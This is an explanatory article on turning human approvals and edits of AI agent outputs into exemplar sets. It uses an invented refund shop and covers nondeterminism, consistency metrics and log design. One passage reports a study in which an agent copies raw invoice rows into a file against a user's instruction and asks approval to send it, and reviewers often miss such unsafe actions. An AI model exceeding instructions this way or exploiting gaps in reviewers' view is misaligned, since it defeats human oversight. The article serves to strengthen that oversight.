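# Using human approvals and rejections of AI agent outputs to build example sets that make agents more consistent

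## How approval decisions become guidance for an agent

Many organisations that use AI agents have a person review the agent's work before it takes effect. The agent drafts a reply, a payment or a database change, and the reviewer approves, edits or rejects it. Each decision produces a labelled case: the request, the agent's proposal and the reviewer's judgement. Developers can use some of these cases to guide the agent's later work. They usually hope that the agent will then treat similar requests alike and that reviewers will have less to correct. A past case that serves as a model for later ones is called an *exemplar*, and it usually consists of an input and its approved output.

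The example throughout is an invented online shop where an agent reads customers' complaints and proposes refunds, which staff review. The shop's *approval log*, the stored record of the agent's outputs and the reviewers' decisions, holds 1,000 decisions. Of those 1,000 proposals, 700 were sound, meaning that the shop's policy and the facts of the order supported the refund, and 300 were not. Nobody at the shop knows these two figures. The log shows only what reviewers decided, and they sometimes approve a bad refund or reject a good one, so the approved cases may not be the 700 sound ones.

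### What an agent is, and why its answers vary

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, code or a database. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an agent differs from a chatbot in that it works in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. The refund agent might read the complaint, look up the order, and search the policy documents before proposing an amount. A *trajectory* is the full record of one run, including the request, the steps, the tool results and the final output.

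The refund agent may propose $40 for a complaint on Monday and $20 for the same complaint on Thursday. Part of the reason is deliberate randomness. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one of them at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so the variation should disappear.

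Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same request. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The cause was server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can slightly change the sum. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small change can alter which one the model picks, and the texts differ from there on. When the researchers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts matched, though in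 a separate speed test the fixed-order software took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software did in 26.

Such differences can have larger effects in an agent, because one altered search query can retrieve a different policy document and so change every later step. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times each on 19 tool-using tasks. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so the variation came from the models. The models mostly called the same tools in the same order but with different arguments, and their final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

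Some of the difference between Monday and Thursday has causes other than chance. The shop may have revised its policy, or the provider may have changed the model; OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for developers, warns that behaviour shifts between model versions. *Run-to-run variance* covers only differences that arise under the same conditions, so it excludes such changes. Exemplars can make one answer so much more probable than the alternatives that small disturbances and random draws seldom change the outcome, though they don't affect rounding on a server.

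### The approval step

A person usually reviews an agent's action just before it runs, if the action has consequences. In the process described in *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for LangChain, a software framework for building agents, the model proposes a tool call, such as "refund $40 to this customer", and the framework checks it against a list of actions that need review. If the action is on the list, the framework halts the run and saves its state. Once the reviewer decides, the run resumes from that state. If the reviewer approves the call, it runs as proposed. If the reviewer edits it, it runs with the changed arguments. If the reviewer rejects it, the call does not run, and the model receives the reviewer's feedback in place of the tool's result.

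Saving the agent's state matters because people may take a long time to respond. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* lists payments among the actions that need oversight. It describes runs that can wait months for an answer and advises developers to set timeouts and reminders. Approval requests also have to reach a person when one agent delegates work to another. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its agent-building kit, explains that when a nested agent requests approval, the request appears on the outer run, where a person can answer it.

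Developers can also put the approval step at other points in the agent's work. In the workflow scheduler Apache Airflow, according to its documentation page *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents*, the review comes after the agent has finished a draft. The reviewer approves it, rejects it or asks for changes, and sees at most five versions by default. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated permission prompts, so its coding product offers a mode in which the user approves the whole plan before the agent acts.

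What an approval means depends on where the review step sits in the agent's workflow. A reviewer who approves a refund call vouches for that amount to that customer. A reviewer who approves a plan to "check the order and refund if the policy allows" hasn't seen the order or the amount, so the approval is poor evidence that the eventual refund was right. The placement of the review step also determines which cases are logged. LangChain lets developers attach a condition to the pause for review, and a shop might use it to review only refunds above $100. Smaller refunds would then go through without a decision, and an example set built from that log would contain only large ones.

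### Once round the loop

Suppose a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The agent looks up the order, finds the damage clause in the policy, and proposes a full refund. The reviewer knows that the policy refunds half the price when a damaged product still works, and changes the amount to $20. The run resumes and the customer gets $20.

The edit gives the agent more information than a rejection would have, because it supplies the right figure as well as showing that $40 was wrong. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) make this distinction in *Learning on the Job*, in their experiments on agents that learn from everyday feedback. In one condition the agent learns only whether it succeeded, and in another it also receives the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Without the correction, the experimenters let the agent draw only a lesson about what to avoid from a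 failed run, because it cannot verify what it should have done instead.

Next the software logs the case. Apache Airflow stores the prompt, every version of the output and all the feedback. The sample audit table in Cloudflare's documentation records only the decision, who made it, when and why, and an identifier for the run. That may be enough for an auditor, but the row can be turned into an example only if the identifier links to the complaint and the proposal.

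The next step is to select logged cases for the exemplar set using an *admission rule*, the test that a case must pass to enter the set. Working systems differ sharply in the rules they use. LangChain's *LLManager* (2025), a small open-source program, recommends whether to approve incoming requests and submits each recommendation to a person. It keeps every answer that the person accepts or edits, together with the request and the explanation. According to *Human feedback in flows*, the documentation of another agent framework, CrewAI, the system stores nothing from a plain approval but turns a correction into a general lesson, which a model applies to the next draft before the reviewer sees it.

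On the refund log, the two rules would produce very different sets. The first would admit the kettle case and every routine approval, including every *false approval*, an output that a reviewer approved although it was wrong or harmful. In its description of the program, LangChain treats the stored examples as accurate because a human has verified them, but this is true only to the extent that reviewers catch mistakes. The second rule would keep something like "refund half the price if the damaged product still works" and discard the routine cases. It excludes false approvals but leaves no record of ordinary work done well.

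Finally, the selected cases guide the agent. Some days later, another customer complains of a toaster with a dented side. The software finds the kettle case among the stored exemplars and adds it to the prompt as an example of minor damage. Guided by that example, the agent proposes refunding half the price. A reviewer approves or rejects the proposal, and the software adds the decision to the log. From this second round on, the log records the behaviour of an agent that earlier approvals have already shaped, so the loop can narrow that behaviour over time.

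*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of such a loop in Airbnb's live customer support, with 40 support workers and more than 5,000 cases. For each case, the system suggested two replies. The worker marked which was better, whether they adopted it and why, whether the system had retrieved relevant knowledge, and what knowledge was missing. Airbnb filtered these annotations, retrained its models on them and redeployed the models. An update had taken three months when staff annotated old cases in spreadsheets, but it took weeks once annotation was part of their daily work. Workers' adoption rate for the suggestions rose by 4.5%.

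### Changing the prompt or changing the weights

The toaster case shows *in-context guidance*, in which the developer puts examples in the model's prompt without changing the model itself. The prompt is all the text the model receives for a request, including its instructions, the complaint and any tool results. A model can pick up a pattern from a few worked cases and apply it to a new one. Google Cloud's *Example Store overview* describes a service for this purpose that stores pairs of inputs and expected outputs, finds those most similar to the current request, and makes new examples available as soon as someone uploads them. LangChain's program does the same on a small scale, fetching ten similar past requests each time.

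*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that turn a prompt into probabilities for the next token. The developer trains the model on the exemplars, which makes each approved output more probable given its input. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and gives training times of minutes or hours. After training, the exemplars no longer need to appear in the prompt, so the shop could train on several hundred refund cases and still send short requests.

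A mistaken example is easier to remove from in-context guidance than from a fine-tuned model. If the shop discovers that one of its exemplars was a false approval, it can delete the case from the guidance, and the next request will not include it. After fine-tuning, the case's influence is spread across the model's weights, so the shop has to retrain without it or return to an earlier version. Tablan and colleagues list other drawbacks of weight updates: the need for training infrastructure, the risk that the model loses existing abilities, and a new round of evaluation and safety checks for every update. OpenAI, however, points out that fine-tuning can use more examples than fit in a single prompt, and that shorter prompts cost less at scale.

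OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, so a team that wants to start fine-tuning now must use another provider or a model whose weights it can download.

### History

The idea is older than language-model agents. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a vehicle from examples of correct steering. A controller trained on demonstrations sees mostly the situations a good driver gets into, but its own small errors soon carry it into unfamiliar ones. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell addressed this in 2011 with DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, an expert labels the right action for the situations it reached, and the learner retrains on everything gathered so far. In human-gated variants such as HG-DAgger (2019), a person takes control only when the learner is going wrong, and those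 interventions become the new training data. A reviewer's edit to an agent's output is similar to such an intervention. Language-model researchers also began to train models on the models' own filtered outputs. STaR (2022) kept the chains of reasoning that ended in a right answer and fine-tuned the model on them.

### More correct, more consistent, or closer to one reviewer's taste

People who build these loops often say they want the agent to be "better" or "more reliable", which can mean more correct or more consistent, and an agent can be one without the other. A refund agent is more correct if more of its proposals fit the policy and the facts, and more consistent if it gives the same refund for the same complaint each time. An agent that refunded every complaint in full would be perfectly consistent, but it would get the kettle complaint wrong every time.

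Measured results show the same gap. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports three identical runs of a database benchmark with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which 65 tasks passed every time, 28 failed every time and only 7 varied. Greater consistency could affect only those 7 tasks, and could make them fail every time as easily as pass. Fixing the 28 consistent failures requires changing what the agent does. Still, instability is a useful warning sign. In Yagubyan's experiments, agents were right in 90.2% of runs where the choice and order of tools was most stable, against 61.2% where it was less stable. The correlation was modest, at 0.32, so a consistent agent may still be wrong.

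Edits to an agent's drafts can teach it the editor's taste. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work, gives the hypothetical example of a marketing editor who keeps softening corporate openings and deleting one particular cliché. An agent that learned those habits would save the editor time, but its drafts would be no more accurate. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) reports that, in practice, some staff edits reflect individual preference or the needs of one case. In its note-taking system, a language model and human reviewers compare the text before and after each edit before the edit is used as training data.

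Reviewers' personal preferences can affect how much money customers get back. If one reviewer approves full refunds for minor damage and a colleague halves them, an example set drawn from both contains contradictory answers to nearly the same complaint. The agent's proposal may then depend on whose case the software happens to retrieve, and examples meant to reduce variance would add to it. If the set comes from the generous reviewer alone, the agent may become more consistent and win more of that reviewer's approvals while departing further from the policy.

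Airbnb's pilot shows this kind of conflict. When Zhao and colleagues trained the reply model on answers that workers clearly preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citation accuracy fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the preferred answers that workers had also adopted, both scores rose above their starting values, to 0.718 for helpfulness and 0.137 for citation accuracy. Liking a reply and being willing to send it to a customer are separate signals, and a log that stores only a single "approved" mark does not distinguish them.

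## Measuring how much an agent varies

If the refund agent's proposals seem steadier after the shop adds exemplars, the shop can't credit the exemplars unless it knows how much the agent varied without them. The approval log doesn't contain that figure because it usually holds one run per complaint, and two similar complaints that ended in different refunds may have differed in their facts. To get a baseline, the shop needs to run the agent several times on each complaint in a fixed set, with no exemplars in the prompt.

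### Taking a baseline

The shop might pick 50 complaints from ordinary work, including kinds the agent often gets wrong, and ask someone who knows the policy to write the right outcome for each. It should keep these complaints out of the exemplar set. Otherwise the answers may later appear in the agent's prompt, and the test will measure copying.

Each run has to start from the same state. If the first run refunds the kettle and the refund stays in the order database, the second run faces a different task because the customer already has the money. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, avoided this by resetting the database before every attempt. They ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 synthetic business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists what to record for each run: the task, the trial,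 the software versions, the budget, how the run ended, and the agent's full configuration, including its model, prompts, tools and memory. Without that record, an evaluator could mistake the effect of a new model version for an effect of the exemplars.

Each run then needs a grade, and the agent's closing message is a poor guide to it. Li and colleagues found that in 81% of 79,853 failed runs, the agent had finished cleanly and made at least one change to the database. Their grader compared the final database with the correct one, so it caught wrong amounts and unwanted extra changes that a reader of the conversation would have missed. Where no such check exists, developers often use a language model as the grader, but its grades vary too. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three full reruns of two agents gave success rates with standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points. Regrading the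 same finished trajectories three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Unless a team runs a model grader more than once on the same trajectories, it will count the grader's variation as the agent's.

### What can differ between runs

Two runs on the same complaint can differ in the result, the tools the agent chose and their order, the arguments it gave those tools, and the wording of its reply. Yagubyan measured tools, arguments and wording separately.

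Yagubyan compared the tools used in two runs by counting the insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, dividing by the length of the longer list, and subtracting the result from one. If one run looks up the order, searches the policy and issues a refund, and another skips the policy search, the lists differ by one deletion out of three, so the similarity is 0.67. The score for arguments is the number of matching name-and-value pairs divided by the number of distinct pairs across both calls. Two refund calls for the same order, one for $40 and one for $20, share one pair out of three and score 0.33. For the final reply, Yagubyan checked only whether the texts matched exactly.

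A pass/fail grade can also hide variation. An agent that offers $40, $35 and $10 for the cracked kettle fails all three times, so its grades look perfectly consistent even though the amounts differ. The shop should store the amounts alongside the grades.

### Where the differences come from

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the causes of variation by the layer of the system where they enter. At the sampling layer, a developer can often reproduce a text by fixing the model, prompt, settings and random seed. The seed doesn't affect the other layers, where the agent may retrieve different documents into its prompt, a tool may time out and trigger a retry, or a database may return a new value.

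Serving hardware matters because of the rounding differences described earlier, and their effect depends on the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives results for several small models under different hardware and batch settings. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 8.39 percentage points for a model trained to reason at length, compared with 1.92 points for an ordinary model of the same size. Longer outputs contain more places where rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. With so few problems, though, a single changed answer moves the score by more than three points.

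A team that hosts its own model can remove this source of variation, but doing so can slow the server. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in a server's output when one request in a batch required exactly repeatable arithmetic, because every other request in the batch had to use the slower method too.

Tool results can change between runs when the tools read live data. A courier may update a delivery status, so a refund that was premature on Monday can become correct on Thursday. *ContractBench* (2026) tested 25 models in a controlled environment, with a simulated clock, a seed for every random element and a temperature of zero. Of the 733 model-and-task pairs, 86.6% gave identical results on three runs, and most of the remaining variation came from a few tasks that depended on timing. Three runs is a lenient test, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would give three identical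 results 73% of the time.

Users are another source of variation. Each of Li and colleagues' tasks always opened with the same request, but a language model wrote the customer's later replies, so the 20 attempts at a task differed in the customer's phrasing as well as in the agent's behaviour. The simulated customer also made mistakes. Two other models flagged 6.3% of its replies for unsupported or contradictory claims, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. Real customers are even harder to account for, because they misremember facts and change their minds. The shop could replay a recorded conversation to remove this variation, but the recording no longer fits once the agent asks a question that the original customer never answered.

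Whether to remove these sources depends on the purpose of the baseline. Yagubyan kept the temperature at 1.0, a common default, to measure agents as people deploy them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set it to zero for every model that supported it, so any variation had to come from elsewhere. They ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks, and results still differed often enough that they rated every model's consistency as low. The live settings are better for the shop because the exemplars will have to work under them. The shop should still freeze the order database, since exemplars can't prevent variation caused by changes in the data, such as a courier updating a delivery status.

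### Separating run-to-run variance from differences between tasks

An average success rate mixes together two kinds of spread. Let pᵢ be the agent's chance of passing task i. Pick a task at random, run the agent once, and score the result 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The variance of that score is

total variance = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ between tasks

If pᵢ is the agent's probability of passing task i, the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the run-to-run variance. A task contributes nothing to it if the agent always passes or always fails, and contributes the maximum, 0.25, if the agent passes half the time. The variance of pᵢ across tasks arises because some tasks are harder for the agent than others. By the law of total variance, these two parts add up to the total variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applied this law to tests of language models, and *Measuring all the noises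 of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the run-to-run part "prediction variance" and the spread between tasks "data variance".

Two refund agents can both be right 70% of the time but differ in how much they vary from run to run. An erratic agent has a 0.7 chance of success on every complaint, so its run-to-run variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and its variance between complaints is zero. A steady agent gets the same 70% of complaints right on every run and the other 30% wrong, perhaps because it refunds every damaged product in full even when the product still works. Its run-to-run variance is zero and its variance between complaints is 0.21. The total variance is the same for both agents, so they can't be told apart by running each complaint only once.

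An agent with zero variance can therefore still be reliably wrong, and a project can reduce variance without improving average accuracy. If exemplars made the erratic agent give a fixed answer to each complaint, right on 70% of them and wrong on 30%, it would behave like the steady agent. Its run-to-run variance would fall from 0.21 to zero, but customers would get the right refund only as often as before.

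Real agents fall between these extremes, but two agents with similar average success can still differ in how much their results vary between runs. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 66.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 65.4%. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts and never passed 106, so its results varied on 160. GPT-5.4 always passed 128 and never passed 45, so its results varied on 334. For Claude Opus 5, run-to-run variance was at most about 0.08 out of a total variance of 0.22, the value it would reach if the agent passed each of its 160 unstable tasks exactly half the time.

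Rabanser and colleagues rescale the run-to-run part into a consistency score, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's chance of success on a task. A task scores 0 if the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail, and 1 if the result is always the same. The erratic agent would score 0.16 and the steady agent 1. An agent that succeeded on 30% of attempts at every task would also score 0.16, so the score is hard to interpret without the success rate.

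### pass^k and the hold rate

Customers and managers may find repeated success easier to think about than variance. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k trials, averaged over tasks. For the erratic agent, pass^4 is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. For the steady agent it is 0.70, because it passes the same 70% of complaints every time. A similarly named measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. It suits work where someone can try several times and keep the best result, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. At the same average success rate, an agent that varies more between trials scores higher on pass@k and lower on pass^k.

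If an agent passes c of n recorded trials on a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The formula gives the chance that k trials drawn from the record were all passes. With 7 passes in 10 trials and k = 4, it is 35/210, or 0.17. The obvious shortcut, (7/10)⁴, gives 0.24, which happens to be the right answer if the true chance is 0.7. But the number of passes in 10 trials fluctuates, and lucky counts raise a fourth power more than unlucky counts lower it. Over many repetitions the shortcut would average 0.30, while the formula would average the true 0.24.

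The formula has its own drawback, since it returns zero for any task with fewer than k passes. Li and colleagues therefore preferred the shortcut, which still separates weak agents on hard tasks. For GPT-5.4 they report a pass^20 of 30.6%, whereas the formula gives 25.2%, the share of tasks the model passed on all 20 attempts. Two pass^k figures can be compared fairly only if they come from the same estimator.

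Ranking agents by how many tasks they pass on every attempt can reverse the order given by their average scores. In the same experiment, GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3%, seven points below GPT-5.4, but it passed 231 tasks on every attempt, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4. The higher average may be worth more if a person checks every proposal, but if refunds go out unchecked, the shop might prefer the agent that succeeds more consistently, provided it can identify the complaints that agent always gets wrong and send them to staff.

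The *hold rate* is the probability that a task passed on one trial is passed again on the next. It is estimated as the share of passed trials whose next trial also passed, excluding each task's last trial. Tablan and colleagues used it to measure whether their agents retained what they had learned. When trials are independent, the hold rate equals the sum of pᵢ² divided by the sum of pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of passing task i, or equivalently pass^2 divided by the average success rate.

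| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Run-to-run variance | 0.21 | 0 |
| Variance between tasks | 0 | 0.21 |
| pass^4 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Hold rate | 0.70 | 1.00 |

An agent can have a high hold rate without having learned anything. Before Tablan and colleagues gave their agents any memory, Mistral Large succeeded on only 6.4% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 on 24.8%, but their hold rates were already 0.61 and 0.70. Most of the passes came from a few tasks that the agents could solve repeatedly. The shop should therefore compare its hold rate after adding exemplars with its own baseline hold rate, not with the average success rate.

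The hold rate is most useful when the agent can learn between trials. Suppose the agent fails on a complaint once, a reviewer's correction enters the exemplar set, and the agent passes the next three times. Its pass^4 for that complaint is zero, the same as if it had learned nothing, but its hold rate is 1 because no pass was followed by a failure. Freezing the exemplar set before the first trial prevents this learning, so pass^k keeps its usual meaning.

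### How many repeats are enough

For one task, the standard error of a success rate p measured over n runs is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.7 and 10 runs it is about 0.145, so an agent that passes 7 times out of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 0.42 to 0.98. Halving the error takes 40 runs. A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run will pass 10 times in a row 35% of the time.

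Ten runs per complaint are therefore too few to show how reliable the agent is on any one complaint, but the error shrinks when the shop averages over many complaints. For the erratic agent, 10 runs on each of 50 complaints give an average success rate with a standard error of about 0.02. For the steady agent, the standard error is about 0.065 if the shop wants to estimate its success rate on future complaints. All of that uncertainty comes from which complaints were in the sample, so the shop can reduce it only by testing more complaints, however often it repeats the same 50.

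With a fixed budget, running new tasks is therefore the better way to measure average success, but measuring consistency requires repeated runs of the same task. The minimum is two runs per complaint. Half the share of complaints on which the two runs disagree estimates the run-to-run variance. The erratic agent's runs would disagree on 42% of complaints, which gives 0.21. With more runs, the shop can multiply each complaint's observed pass rate by its observed failure rate, multiply the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for the small sample, where n is the number of runs per complaint, and average across complaints.

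Detecting a small improvement takes many more runs than people tend to use. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories from coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The success rate from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. A gain of two or three points reported from one run could therefore be noise. Individual tasks can also change result between runs when the average is stable. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, the standard deviation of the overall pass rate was at most 3.2 points for all three models tested, but for two of them 21 or 22 tasks changed result between runs.

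*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives a formula for choosing the number of runs when comparing versions of an agent on the same task. Let r be the share of the variance in single-run scores that comes from real differences between the versions. The average of n runs then has a reliability of nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes four runs if r is 0.5 and 16 runs if r is 0.2. The shop can estimate r from a small pilot with and without exemplars before paying for the full test.

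The shop should not treat 10 runs on each of 50 complaints as 500 separate pieces of evidence, because runs on the same complaint share its difficulty. Li and colleagues and Tablan and colleagues both accounted for this with a bootstrap. They drew tasks at random with replacement, kept all the runs of each task they drew, recalculated the result, and repeated this many times to see how much the result varied. For a before-and-after comparison, the shop should draw the same complaints for both conditions, so that a hard complaint counts equally against each.

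### Which variation is worth reducing

Yagubyan found that agreement between runs averaged 0.87 for the choice and order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. Stable tool use correlated with success, but for agreement on arguments the correlation was just 0.12, which could easily be chance. Many of the differences in arguments were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another when the lookup ignored capitalization.

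The link between stable tool use and success comes partly from the grading. Yagubyan counted a run as correct only if the agent had called every required tool, so an agent that sometimes skipped one scored lower on both consistency and correctness. The paper's text also describes the groups with 90.2% and 61.2% success as two halves of the data, while its chart labels them the top and bottom thirds. It is plausible that agents with more stable tool use succeed more often, but a shop shouldn't expect the same gap in its own agent.

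Arguments still matter, since they include the refund amount and the order number. In the customer-service tasks that Rabanser and colleagues examined, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation for every model. Li and colleagues found a wrong value in at least one database field in 78% of failed runs. An average over all arguments gives a changed search phrase the same weight as a changed sum of money, so the shop would do better to track the amount, the customer and the order separately, and to let search phrases and the wording of replies vary as long as the facts in them are right.

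Unclear requests cause some of the variation, and exemplars may be the wrong remedy for it. Agreement on arguments averaged 0.52 on Yagubyan's deliberately vague tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", against 0.72 on the others. If the refund policy doesn't say whether a dented toaster counts as damaged, the agent's answers will vary and so may the reviewers'. Clarifying the policy would make both more consistent. Comparing trajectories can help locate such problems, since 60% of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps. For example, the shop might find that the agent sometimes starts with a policy search and sometimes goes straight to a refund.

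The shop can also use the baseline to decide what kind of help each complaint needs. If the agent passes some runs and fails others, it can already produce the right answer, and an approved run can serve as an example to make that answer more likely. If it fails all 10 runs, there may be no good run to approve, so the right answer has to come from a reviewer's edit or a change to the instructions.

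## What to record, and how far an approval can be trusted

The shop can reuse a reviewer's edit only if the log has enough detail to reconstruct the case. Even with a complete record, the approved cases include some mistakes that reviewers missed, and the share of mistakes depends on how carefully reviewers check.

### The log record

The table lists the fields of a usable record, with the kettle refund as the example.

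| Field | In the kettle case | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Request and context | The complaint, the order record, the policy text the agent retrieved | Replaying the case with a new model or prompt; building the input half of an exemplar |
| Full trajectory | Every tool call, with its arguments and result | Finding the step that went wrong |
| What the reviewer saw | "Refund $40", with or without the order and the policy | Knowing what the approval covers |
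| Decision | Edited | Keeping approvals, edits, rejections and expired requests apart |
| Edited version | $20 in place of $40 | A right answer, paired with a wrong one |
| Reason | "Still works, so half price" | Applying the correction to other complaints |
| Reviewer | A staff number | Comparing reviewers; spotting one who approves everything |
| Time spent | 12 seconds | Finding approvals too fast for anyone to have read the case |
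| Policy and model version | The March policy; the model's release name | Retiring exemplars when the policy changes |
| Later outcome | No further complaint; an audit agrees with $20 | Finding false approvals |

The context should be saved as a copy rather than a link, because the order record and the policy page will both change, and a link might then lead to a clause that contradicts the refund. Microsoft's *Build active learning from human feedback*, a training unit about an invented retailer, includes sample code that turns rejections into test cases. The code stores the request, the proposal, the right action, the reason, the reviewer and a trajectory identifier. It has no field for what the reviewer saw, how long the review took or which policy was in force.

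An approval covers only what the reviewer could see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send it. The tool, recipient and file name all look harmless, so the reviewer would have to see the earlier steps to spot the problem.

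The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe actions, and varied the approval screen. Volunteers with a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions. The rate was 43.3% when the screen added the exact arguments of the tool call, and 32.5% when it also showed the user's original instruction and a log of every step. It was 24.2% when the screen linked those steps into one statement of what the action would do. The last drop may be due to chance, since the plausible range after adjustment ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Decisions took longer with the fuller screens, with a median of 33 to 39 seconds against 16 for the conventional prompt.

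Outcomes become known later and can be judged at several levels. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* distinguishes between whether a tool call succeeded, whether the agent completed the task correctly, and whether the user got what they wanted. For a refund, this means checking whether the payment went through, whether the amount fits the policy, and whether the customer wrote back. The third check can mislead, because a customer who received $20 too much has no reason to complain. Finding overly generous refunds requires auditing them against the policy.

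### Approvals, edits, silence and expired requests

Four different events can end up in a log under the same label. One is an explicit approval, where a person looked at the proposal and let it through unchanged. Another is an approval after edits, which applies to the edited version and counts against the original, so the log has to keep both. Such edits can be common. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 55 programming students handled single-line code suggestions from a tool called Clover. On average, a student accepted 17.1 suggestions with the Tab key and kept them unchanged, and accepted another 17.7 but changed them immediately. A log that recorded only the key press would have treated all of them as approvals.

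Silence is weaker evidence, because it may mean that nobody looked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Most of those rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. If the shop lets refunds under $15 through without review, the log should mark them "no decision", and they can enter the exemplar set only after someone has checked them.

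An expired request records no judgement of the agent's output. The reviewer may have been ill, or the complaint may have arrived on a Friday evening. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a common principle under which an agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision, so a refund should not be paid if its approval request has expired. The expired request should not count as a rejection either, because the agent would then learn from when reviewers were available.

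### How many approved cases are sound

The *purity* of the approved cases is the share of them that are sound. Let s be the share of all proposals that are sound, a the share of sound proposals that reviewers approve, and b the share of unsound proposals that they approve. Then

purity = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

The refund log has 700 sound and 300 unsound proposals, so s is 0.7. If reviewers approve 95% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones, they approve 665 + 120 = 785 refunds, of which 85% are sound. If they approve only 10% of the unsound ones, they approve 665 + 30 = 695, of which 96% are sound. The table adds three cases, two of which use the approval rates that Hossain and colleagues measured.

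| Reviewers | Sound, approved | Unsound, approved | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 95% of sound, 40% of unsound | 665 | 120 | 85% |
| Approve 95% of sound, 10% of unsound | 665 | 30 | 96% |
| Approve everything | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Plain prompt (91.7% and 55.0%) | 642 | 165 | 80% |
| Linked evidence (85.8% and 24.2%) | 601 | 73 | 89% |

For a set of exemplars, approving an unsound case does more damage than rejecting a sound one. Suppose the stricter reviewers became more cautious and approved only 80% of sound refunds, while still approving 10% of unsound ones. The set would lose 105 sound cases, but its purity would fall only from 96% to 95%. The extra refusals would hurt customers, so the shop may prefer to let reviewers work normally and apply the caution afterwards, in its rule for admitting examples.

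The shop doesn't know s, a or b, but it can estimate purity by having someone who knows the policy regrade a random sample of approved refunds. With 100 cases and a true purity of 85%, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points. To estimate b, the shop can add known errors to the review queue, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. If reviewers approve 20 of 50 planted bad refunds, the estimate of b is 40%, with a standard error of about 7 points. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, since reviewers will catch a refund that is thousands of dollars too high more often than one that is $20 too high. The software must block payment of the planted refunds even when a reviewer approves them.

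### How closely reviewers look

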